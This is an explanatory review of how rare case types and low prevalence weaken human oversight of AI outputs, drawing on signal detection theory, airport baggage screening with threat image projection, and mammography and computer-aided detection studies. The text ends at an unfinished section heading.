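# Human oversight of AI when overseers rarely encounter the type of case

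## What makes a case rare for an overseer, and why that matters

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight depends on whether the person checking the system, the overseer, can recognise a mistake. That ability is least certain for case types (categories of situation that call for their own knowledge) that the overseer seldom meets.

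Suppose two hospitals install the same AI system for head scans. It marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a doctor reviews each result. One hospital is a specialist centre that reads 20,000 head scans a year, 200 of which show one unusual pattern of bleeding. The other is a small hospital that reads 2,000 and sees the pattern four times, perhaps on four different doctors' shifts. One night the system fails to mark such a bleed. The software and the scan would be the same at either hospital, but the reviewing doctor at the centre would have seen this pattern last week, while the one at the small hospital may have last seen it as a trainee.

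### Prevalence, exposure and the AI's error rate

"Rare" can refer to several facts about that night. One is prevalence, the share of an overseer's cases that are of a given type. It is 1% at the centre and 0.2% at the small hospital, and it affects what a doctor expects to find on the next scan. Some specialists always work at very low prevalence. In North American breast screening, three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas laboratory search tasks usually contain a target half the time.

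Exposure is how many cases of a type an overseer has handled, and how recently. It often rises with prevalence, but not always. A clinic that reads only 400 head scans a year and finds the unusual bleed in four of them has the same 1% prevalence as the specialist centre but a fiftieth of the exposure. Breast screening can combine low prevalence with high exposure. Nearly every mammogram is normal, but a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year sees 15 to 20 cancers annually and a few hundred over a long career.

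The AI's mistakes can also be rare, whatever the case type. If the system in the example overlooks one in twenty of the unusual bleeds, doctors at the centre face ten such errors a year and doctors at the small hospital face one every five years. Reliable systems therefore give their overseers little practice in catching errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes failures as particularly hard for people to detect when a system is highly reliable. Even a specialist who knows a condition thoroughly can go almost without seeing the software get it wrong. A good overall record may also hide a poor record on one case type, and someone who sees four such cases a year has little chance of finding out.

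### Misses, false alarms, discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory can be used to separate these effects. Engineers developed it for radar, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate it with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to drive or cycle. Some grey skies bring rain and others do not, so even a careful commuter will make mistakes. A miss is a failure to report a target that is present, such as cycling on a day that turns wet, and a false alarm is a report of a target that is absent, such as driving on a day that stays dry.

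Two properties of the observer determine how often each mistake happens. Discrimination, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets. In the standard model, evidence from non-targets and evidence from targets form two bell curves on the same scale, with the target curve higher up. d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on that scale above which the observer says "present". Moving the criterion reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, and only a higher d′ allows fewer of both.

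Researchers estimate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) from a person's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. The formulas are d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "absent".

An overseer's target may be the bleed itself or an error by the AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) take the second view in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* and ask what affects people's ability to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs and their readiness to report them. The mathematics is the same, but the relevant prevalence is then the AI's error rate.

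### How much evidence an ideal observer demands

Lynn and colleagues give the expected value of any criterion as the sum of the values of the four possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Prevalence enters that sum directly. If correct answers cost nothing, the best policy follows in one step. Saying "present" risks a false alarm, and saying "absent" risks a miss. The observer should say "present" when the expected cost of a miss is the larger of the two, which happens when

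likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is prevalence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is when a target is present than when it is absent. The rule is general, and *Performance Analysis of Ground Target Detection Utilizing Beidou Satellite Reflected Signals* applies the same threshold to satellite signals reflected off objects on the ground.

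Suppose an observer has d′ = 2 and both kinds of error are equally bad. When half of all cases contain a target, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 1, which puts the criterion midway between the two curves, and the observer misses about 16% of targets. When one case in a hundred contains a target, the threshold rises to 99 and the criterion moves into the upper end of the target curve. The observer then misses about 90% of targets, even though d′ is still 2.

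| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Targets missed | False alarms among non-targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, missing nine targets in ten is the right policy. In 10,000 cases with 100 targets, the strict observer makes about 90 misses and 5 false alarms. An observer who kept the threshold at 1 would make only about 16 misses, but some 1,570 false alarms. An overlooked bleed, however, does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the right threshold is 1 again, and the extra false alarms are worth accepting. The danger for oversight is that an overseer's threshold will rise with the rarity of the case without enough allowance for the harm a miss would do.

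People do shift in the direction of the rule. In a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, a literature mostly about people searching without AI. Low prevalence made the criterion much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on the pooled measure, and had no reliable effect on d′. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

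Some of the misses may instead be due to mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses, although the researchers do not conclude that prevalence has no direct effect. Mind wandering was also associated with more false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion for saying "present" would reduce them. Some apparent excess caution may therefore be lost attention, in which case changing what overseers expect would help only if it also kept them attentive. The experiment used simple shapes and no AI, and a doctor with a patient waiting may be less prone to mind wandering.

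### Why a strict criterion and a lack of knowledge need different remedies

A doctor may overlook an unusual bleed on a scan because the shadow seemed too faint to report, or because it looked the same as a harmless variation. Hospital records would show the same miss in either case.

With a threshold of 1, a doctor whose low exposure has left d′ at 1 misses 31% of targets and raises a false alarm on 31% of non-targets. A manager who tells the doctor to report anything suspicious might bring misses down to 16%, but false alarms would then reach 50%, and colleagues would soon stop taking the reports seriously. The doctor lacks knowledge and needs training, images for comparison or escalation, which means passing the case to someone with more experience. Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring in general requires overseers to have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them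 correctly, and that experience and feedback on past outcomes shape the interpretation.

Training does much less for a doctor who can recognise the bleed but demands too much evidence. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, raising d′ from 2 to 3 still leaves an ideal observer missing about half of all targets. The remedy has to change how often the doctor expects a bleed or how much weight they give to a miss. Telling the doctor how serious each error is may not be enough, because Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adjust their criterion to the payoffs. Another approach is to show the overseer more targets, for instance by inserting test cases whose answers the organisers already know.

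Expertise appears to offer little protection against a shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). They also found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift, probably because most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. So feedback meant to improve an overseer's knowledge can make the criterion worse if the overseer mainly learns from it that the condition almost never occurs.

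One experiment with simulated AI advice shows the same separation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from pre-generated GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say "present" than people working alone, but their discrimination (d′) did not differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion, or standard of evidence, as those without AI. Knowledge of the task predicted d′ but had no effect on the criterion. The tasks were word puzzles, with 20 trials per person, and the recommendations made people more willing to say "present", which is the opposite of the effect of low prevalence. The result is still evidence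 against assuming that better-informed overseers will automatically hold a steadier criterion.

### Automation bias

The AI's output is itself evidence, and overseers who give it too much weight show automation bias. They may follow wrong advice (a commission error) or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept, which began in aviation research (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*).

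The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with discounting contradictory information. Its evidence for the two together comes from aviation and monitoring tasks that used non-AI automation. For AI, it cites evidence from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

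Some deference is rational, and the threshold rule shows how much. Suppose the system marks 90% of bleeds and leaves 90% of normal scans unmarked. At 1% prevalence, the odds against a bleed start at 99 to 1, and an unmarked scan lengthens them to 891 to 1. A doctor should therefore demand stronger evidence before overruling the system, provided that the doctor's errors and the system's are independent. But if the system finds only half of the unusual bleeds, an unmarked scan should lengthen the odds against that type to only 178 to 1. A doctor who relies on the overall figure of 90% gives the missing mark five times the weight it should have. At four cases a year, it will take a long time to correct this mistake through experience.

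It is less clear whether experience protects against automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. Those with more professional experience relied less on the AI. This appears to conflict with Benk and Miller's finding that task knowledge did not change the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needed before saying yes. But Rosbach and colleagues measured something different, how closely a numerical estimate followed the AI's. Years in a profession also differ from exposure to a case type, since a pathologist with two decades of practice may have seen a particular tumour only twice.

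## Airport baggage screening: rare threats and inserted test images

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs. Real threats are rare, so a screener gets very few chances to find one, and screeners may never learn about the ones they miss. Many airports therefore insert pictures of threats into images of real bags and record whether the screener notices. These records, along with twenty years of laboratory experiments, show in some detail how rarity affects people who check things all day. Very little of this evidence involves AI. In most of the studies, people searched images without help, so the findings apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

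### Misses rise as targets become rarer

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search displays somewhat like the images that baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

Another experiment used targets that appeared at different frequencies. Half of the trials contained a target, so people had no reason to expect an empty display. They still missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. People seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears, as well as to how often they have to say "present". A screener who confiscates bottles of water all day may still be slow to notice a detonator. By analogy, someone who corrects an AI system's common mistakes every day could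 still overlook an unusual one.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have seen about as many of them. To rule out lack of practice as the cause, the researchers kept the number of targets roughly the same and changed the number of trials. People missed 41% of targets when there were 40 in 4,000 trials, and 11% when there were 34 in 100 trials. Tiredness may explain some of that gap, since 4,000 trials take far longer than 100. The volunteers were looking for everyday objects, so the comparison does not show what happens when an overseer has never learned what the target looks like.

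### A stricter criterion and earlier quitting

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the extra misses to changes in two decisions. A person searching a bag looks at one object after another and judges whether each is a threat. When threats are rare, they apply a stricter criterion to that judgement. They also decide sooner to stop looking. In the experiments, prevalence affected the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent", but not discrimination (d′) or the time people took to report a target. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a shift in a single overall criterion could not explain these results.

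The two changes multiply each other's effect. The share of threats missed is

1 − (share looked at before quitting × share of those recognised as threats)

If a screener looks at 95% of threats and recognises 95% of those, about 10% get through. If both figures fall to 80%, 36% get through. Searching for longer would raise only the share of threats the screener looks at.

Early quitting cannot fully explain missed rare targets in every task. People also miss them when watching a continuous video feed, which has no separate images to stop searching too soon. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how strongly an item must register before the observer responds to it.

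### Hasty answers that people would take back

People may notice some of the targets they report as absent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people who have answered "absent" hundreds of times in a row often press the key too fast and realise a moment later that a target was there. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects over 1,400 trials. Half the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

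| Trials with a target | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Letting people correct their responses removed most of the extra misses, and they used the option almost entirely to fix misses. People without the option slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare target, even though nobody had told them of the miss, so at least some of them seem to have noticed it.

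Fleck and Mitroff's data do not support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%, and a group of ten people is too small to show that the rise was chance. They also doubted that hasty answers matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Their volunteers took less than three seconds per display, which is closer to the three to five seconds a screener spends on a bag.

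Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Attempts to slow people down have had mixed results. When Wolfe and colleagues penalised very fast answers with "speeding tickets", people still missed targets fairly often. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people may have just waited before starting to search. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which enforced delays did reduce the shift in criterion.

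Haste therefore probably explains part of the effect, and a larger part when people work quickly. An "undo" button is easy to add and should help most where people approve items every few seconds, but it will do little for a screener who looked straight at a threat and judged it harmless.

### Extremely rare targets

Real threats are much rarer than the targets in most experiments. Caruso and colleagues note that most low-prevalence studies set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied rarer targets by analysing millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search bags for illegal items.

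The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

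The 73% miss rate is a poor guide to how often trained staff would miss such items. The players were not professionals, and nothing serious depended on their answers. The game also doesn't separate the effect of low prevalence from the effect of limited exposure. Someone who had searched 1,000 bags would have seen a typical ultra-rare item once or twice at most, and may not have known what it looked like.

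Trained staff can also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of bags. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the last one, though practice on the earlier sets may have contributed.

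A laboratory result supports the same remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses, including pairing up searchers and forcing slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped searchers detect more of the rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from searchers being more willing to report a target.

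### How threat image projection works

Airports apply a similar idea during normal work. They use threat image projection, which adds pictures of threats to X-ray images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works in cabin-baggage screening:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. At the airport they studied, each of two libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of each item.
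2. The software selects a small share of bags, typically 1% to 4%, and merges a random threat image into the X-ray at a random position.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
4. The system shows immediately whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
5. The system records a hit or a miss. Supervisors review each screener's hit rate, often every six months, and European Union rules require extra training for anyone below a set minimum.

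The inserted images are meant to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Screeners do not get a message after each harmless bag confirming that it was harmless. This is useful because Caruso and colleagues linked such constant confirmation to a larger shift in criterion.

It is less clear how far the method offsets the low-prevalence effect. The airport inserted threats into 2.9% of images, which is still a low prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31% of targets at 2% prevalence when they could not correct themselves. By the threshold formula, an observer who weighs misses and false alarms equally would still need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 33 to 1 against a threat. Buser and colleagues' study shows how well the method measures screeners, but it had no comparison group working without inserted images, so it does not show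 how much the method improves their detection of real threats.

Inserted images may create a new kind of miss. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system displays a message that no fictional item is present. Such a screener could flag a real bomb, take the message to mean a false alarm, and relax. They recommend frequent covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, to keep screeners expecting real threats.

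### How many test images a fair score needs

Some inserted threats are obvious and others are hard to see, so a screener's hit rate depends partly on luck. Over 100 images, a screener who detects 80% in the long run could easily score between 72% and 88%. To find out how many images are needed for a reliable hit rate, Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019.

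The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation is real and 30% is error. To estimate it, they split each screener's results at random into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times.

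Longer tests are more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

The predictions closely matched what the researchers observed. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7 while the average hit rate was below 90%. To find the length needed for a higher reliability, the formula can be rearranged:

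k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires k = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71, or about 171 images. Raising it to 0.9 requires k = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.86, or about 386 images. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if someone can be sent for retraining because of a low score.

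| Images needed per screener | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, starting from 100 images | 100 | 171 | 386 |
| Airport, first half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Airport, eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 inserted images in half a year, which meant inspecting nearly 12,000 bags at an insertion rate of 2.9%. That was well over the number of images needed for 0.8 at the start of the study but barely enough by the end, when 82% of screeners had seen too few. No screener had seen the 728 images needed for 0.9.

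The number rose because hit rates rose. Once most screeners score close to the maximum, their scores no longer show who is better. The screeners may have improved at the job, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but with four views of each item, a library of 1,000 images contains only about 250 different objects. They advise airports to replace easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

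These numbers are for all threats together, but a score for one type of threat can only use images of that type. Suppose 15% of inserted images show knives. The average screener would see about 52 knife images in half a year, and if each were as informative as the average inserted image, a knife score would have a reliability of about 0.55. A manager could therefore know fairly well how good a screener is overall but have little idea whether that person recognises knives.

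Hospitals have far fewer cases to work with. If the bag-screening figures applied to scans, a doctor's results on four unusual bleeds would have a reliability of about 0.09, so more than nine-tenths of the variation between doctors' results would be due to chance. Inserted test cases could make up the shortage, but they would add a lot of work. At a small hospital where four doctors share 1,000 head scans in half a year, giving each doctor 100 test cases would add 400 scans to the 1,000 real ones. The method is practical for airports because each screener sees thousands of bags. A hospital of that size would probably have to settle for group scores, pool results with other hospitals or test its doctors outside normal work.

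### Whether the scores reflect real detection

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting badly inserted pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' hit rates on inserted images with their results in covert tests (the paper gives the number of tests as both 1,184 and 1,194). Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher hit rates did better. The odds of finding the item were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average (the paper gives the odds ratio as both 1.481 and 1.463). Such a screener would detect about 85% of items, compared with 79% for a typical screener.

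This is good evidence that the scores are meaningful, but they leave much of the variation in detection unexplained. The difficulty of the covert test mattered more than the scores, with the odds of success in the hardest category about an eighth of those in the easiest. Hit rates were also higher on inserted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not imply that a screener will find 90% of real threats. The study covered only one airport. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere.

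The scores also leave out false alarms. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or the criterion, so the rules prescribe the same training for a screener who lacks knowledge and for one who demands too much evidence. Systems that show complete prepared images of bags, which some airports use for checked luggage, can include bags known to be harmless, and so can measure false alarms.

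Some inserted images are also unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 inserted images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. They judged that 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. In total, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

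Most of the problems came from trays of loose items. About 65% of the images with a threat added to a tray looked wrong, compared with 8% for bags. Trays have few objects to obscure the added image, and flaws were also less common in more cluttered bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. They also warn that screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats, which would raise hit rates without making anyone safer. Testing overseers with artificial AI errors would carry the same risk if the errors looked artificial.

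### Students and professionals with automated detection

In all of these studies people searched without automated help. Newer X-ray machines can mark suspicious objects, which makes the screener partly an overseer of the machine. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never screened baggage. Both groups searched 265 X-ray images for guns and knives, and half of each group had an automated aid. The aid could put a red frame around the whole bag or around the suspicious object, and participants could turn it off. It was a simulation programmed to be right 75% of the time, so the experiment did not test a working AI detector.

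The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but left the professionals' almost unchanged, at 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. The difference between the two gains fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups also became readier to say "present". The average d′ and criterion in each group imply roughly these error rates:

| Group | Threats missed | False alarms among harmless bags |
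|---|---|---|
| Students, no aid | 52% | 11% |
| Students, with aid | 33% | 15% |
| Professionals, no aid | 24% | 6% |
| Professionals, with aid | 16% | 9% |

The professionals missed fewer threats with the aid, but almost entirely because they needed less evidence to report one. The students became somewhat better at telling threats from harmless objects, but they still missed more threats with the aid than the professionals did without it. If this holds for working systems, an automated detector can narrow the gap between inexperienced and experienced staff but will not close it.

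Chavaillaz and colleagues also report that professionals followed the aid more than students did. Professionals answered "present" for 76% of the images the aid flagged and "absent" for 96% of those it cleared, compared with 58% and 88% for students. This agreement doesn't show that professionals relied on the aid more, because a professional who can see the gun will agree with a correct alarm even if the alarm had no influence. The result therefore may not contradict Rosbach and colleagues, who found that experienced pathologists relied less on an AI's estimates. The figures for professionals also exclude three of the fifteen in the aided group, who worked without any support from the aid.

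The experiment cannot show how either group would cope with a detector that misses threats, because this one never missed any. Its only mistakes were false alarms and frames around the wrong object, so its "no target" messages were always correct. Half of the bags contained a weapon, so the experiment also did not reproduce the rarity of threats that makes the real job hard. The dangerous case for an airport is a rare threat that the detector leaves unmarked and a screener who has learned that unmarked bags are safe. Airports could test for this by inserting test images of threats that the detector is known to miss.

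## Breast screening: experts, rare cancers and computer prompts

In breast screening, as in baggage screening, nearly every image is normal. But the people who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) are experts, many with years of practice. They decide whether to call each woman back for more tests, which is known as a recall. Two people read every mammogram in most European programmes, while a single reader is more common in the United States. Computers have marked suspicious areas on mammograms for decades, and AI systems have begun to determine which mammograms get a second reader, or any reader at all.

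### Cancers slipped into routine work

Most evidence on rare targets comes from volunteers in laboratories, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work at a large teaching hospital. They gave invented names to 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them into the screening queue over nine months. Screening had caught some of the cancers. The others were visible in hindsight on mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before the diagnosis.

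Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the queue, and each test case went to only one of them. The added cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a test case was out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases, half of which were cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

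| | Routine work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among normal cases | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The first two rows are the study's results, and the last two are calculated from them with the standard formulas. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the one in false alarms was not. Each of the 15 cancers missed in routine work was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The radiologists therefore had the knowledge to recognise many of the cancers that the practice overlooked.

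The images carried marks from a computer-aided detection program, but the experiment did not measure the marks' effect. Its results are evidence about experts and rare targets, and apply to the oversight of modern AI by analogy.

### The clinic and the laboratory

The two halves of the experiment differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, radiologists believed they were looking after patients and had a day's work to get through, whereas in the laboratory they knew they were in a study and that their reports would not affect anyone's treatment.

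Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that a cleaner experiment is impossible. If they had raised the share of cancers in the clinic to even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. Matching the clinic's prevalence in the laboratory would have meant asking them to read thousands of normal mammograms. They also argue that low motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real. The pattern of errors, with more misses and somewhat fewer false alarms, also matches the effect of low prevalence in other searches.

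This answer deals with motivation better than with the other differences. Interruptions or time pressure could cause even highly motivated doctors to miss more cancers in a clinic. Readers may also have become more willing to report cancer in the laboratory because no woman would have to come back for a biopsy, which would produce the same pattern as a change in prevalence. The experiment shows convincingly that experts miss cancers in routine work that they can find under other conditions, but it does not show that prevalence accounts for the whole gap between 30% and 12%.

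Evans and colleagues report that a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues varied prevalence and found no change in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal case. It measures discrimination across all possible criteria, so it can stay the same while a reader becomes much less willing to recall anyone. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which is consistent with a shift in criterion.

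The two studies are therefore compatible. The d′ values in the table differ by 0.4, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance with only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, each read once in the clinic. The change in criterion is less likely to be due to chance. Both studies suggest that rarity mainly affects how much evidence experts demand, as it does with volunteers.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use inserted cases to check performance, much as airports use threat image projection. Their version took a lot of manual work because someone had to invent each patient's records and keep the results out of the official files. There were only three or four cancers per radiologist, so it could measure the performance of the practice as a whole but not of individual doctors.

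### When a computer prompt should appear

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether the timing of these marks matters when cancers are rare. The participants were 40 young people from a university's volunteer pool, not radiologists, with 20 in each of two experiments. They learned to recognise a few cancers in a short training session, then viewed 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 10% of which had a cancer pasted into them.

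The prompts were red boxes placed by the experimenter, so no working AI was involved. Of every 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had a box somewhere else on the image and 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box.

In the first experiment, the box appeared either with the image or only if the participant asked for it after giving a first answer. In the second, it appeared either with the image or always after the first answer, which participants could then change.

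| Experiment | When the prompt appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | After the person's own search | 21% | No significant difference |

People who could choose whether to see the prompt asked for it on only 34% of images, and no more often when a cancer was present than when it was absent. An optional second opinion is of limited use if people cannot tell when they need it. However, the participants may have been less careful than a doctor would be. In the first experiment, many answers came within a fifth of a second of the image appearing, and Kunar excluded these from the analysis.

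Showing the prompt after people had done their own search gave the fewest misses, and Kunar recommends it as the default for all clinics. American regulators already required radiologists to read the image alone before turning on CAD. But the benefit came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was right, people missed 11% of cancers if the box appeared after their search and 6% if it appeared at the start, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. When a cancer had no box, the timing made no significant difference.

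The best timing therefore depends on how good the software is. If waiting costs five percentage points on correctly marked cancers, it pays only when

share of cancers with a misplaced mark × misses avoided on those cancers > share correctly marked × 5 percentage points

In the experiment, the software misplaced the mark on 20% of cancers and marked 60% correctly, so reading first has to avoid at least 15 percentage points of misses on the misplaced marks to break even. If a system misplaced the mark on 5% and marked 90% correctly, reading first would have to avoid 90 points, which is hardly possible. It may still be worthwhile with such a system because it keeps the reader in practice, but this experiment is not good evidence that it would catch more cancers. Reading first also helps little with the error that worries overseers most, a cancer that the software leaves unmarked.

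### Warning readers that the aid makes mistakes

A simpler remedy would be to tell people not to trust the prompts too much. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) report three experiments, each with 40 participants untrained in reading mammograms. Half the participants in each experiment read a message about the benefits of the prompts, and half read one about their risks.

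In the first experiment, half the images contained a growth, and a mild warning that prompts could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. In the second, one group received a much stronger warning that the prompts were often wrong and that they should ignore them, while the other group was told to use them. When half the images contained cancers, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms if the box was in the wrong place, and did no worse if it was in the right place.

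The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancers in only 10% of images. False alarms fell again, but misses did not fall significantly. Each group had about 20 people, which could have been too few to detect a modest benefit. No group saw a neutral message, so some of the difference in false alarms may have come from praise making the other group more trusting.

People told to ignore the boxes still missed fewer cancers when a box was in the right place, so the instruction did not stop the boxes from influencing them. For rare cases, it is sensible to conclude that warnings can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot be relied on to prevent misses. A warning that an AI system makes mistakes gives overseers a reason to doubt its alarms, but it does not make an unmarked cancer easier to see or make them more likely to expect one.

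### The wording of the recommendation

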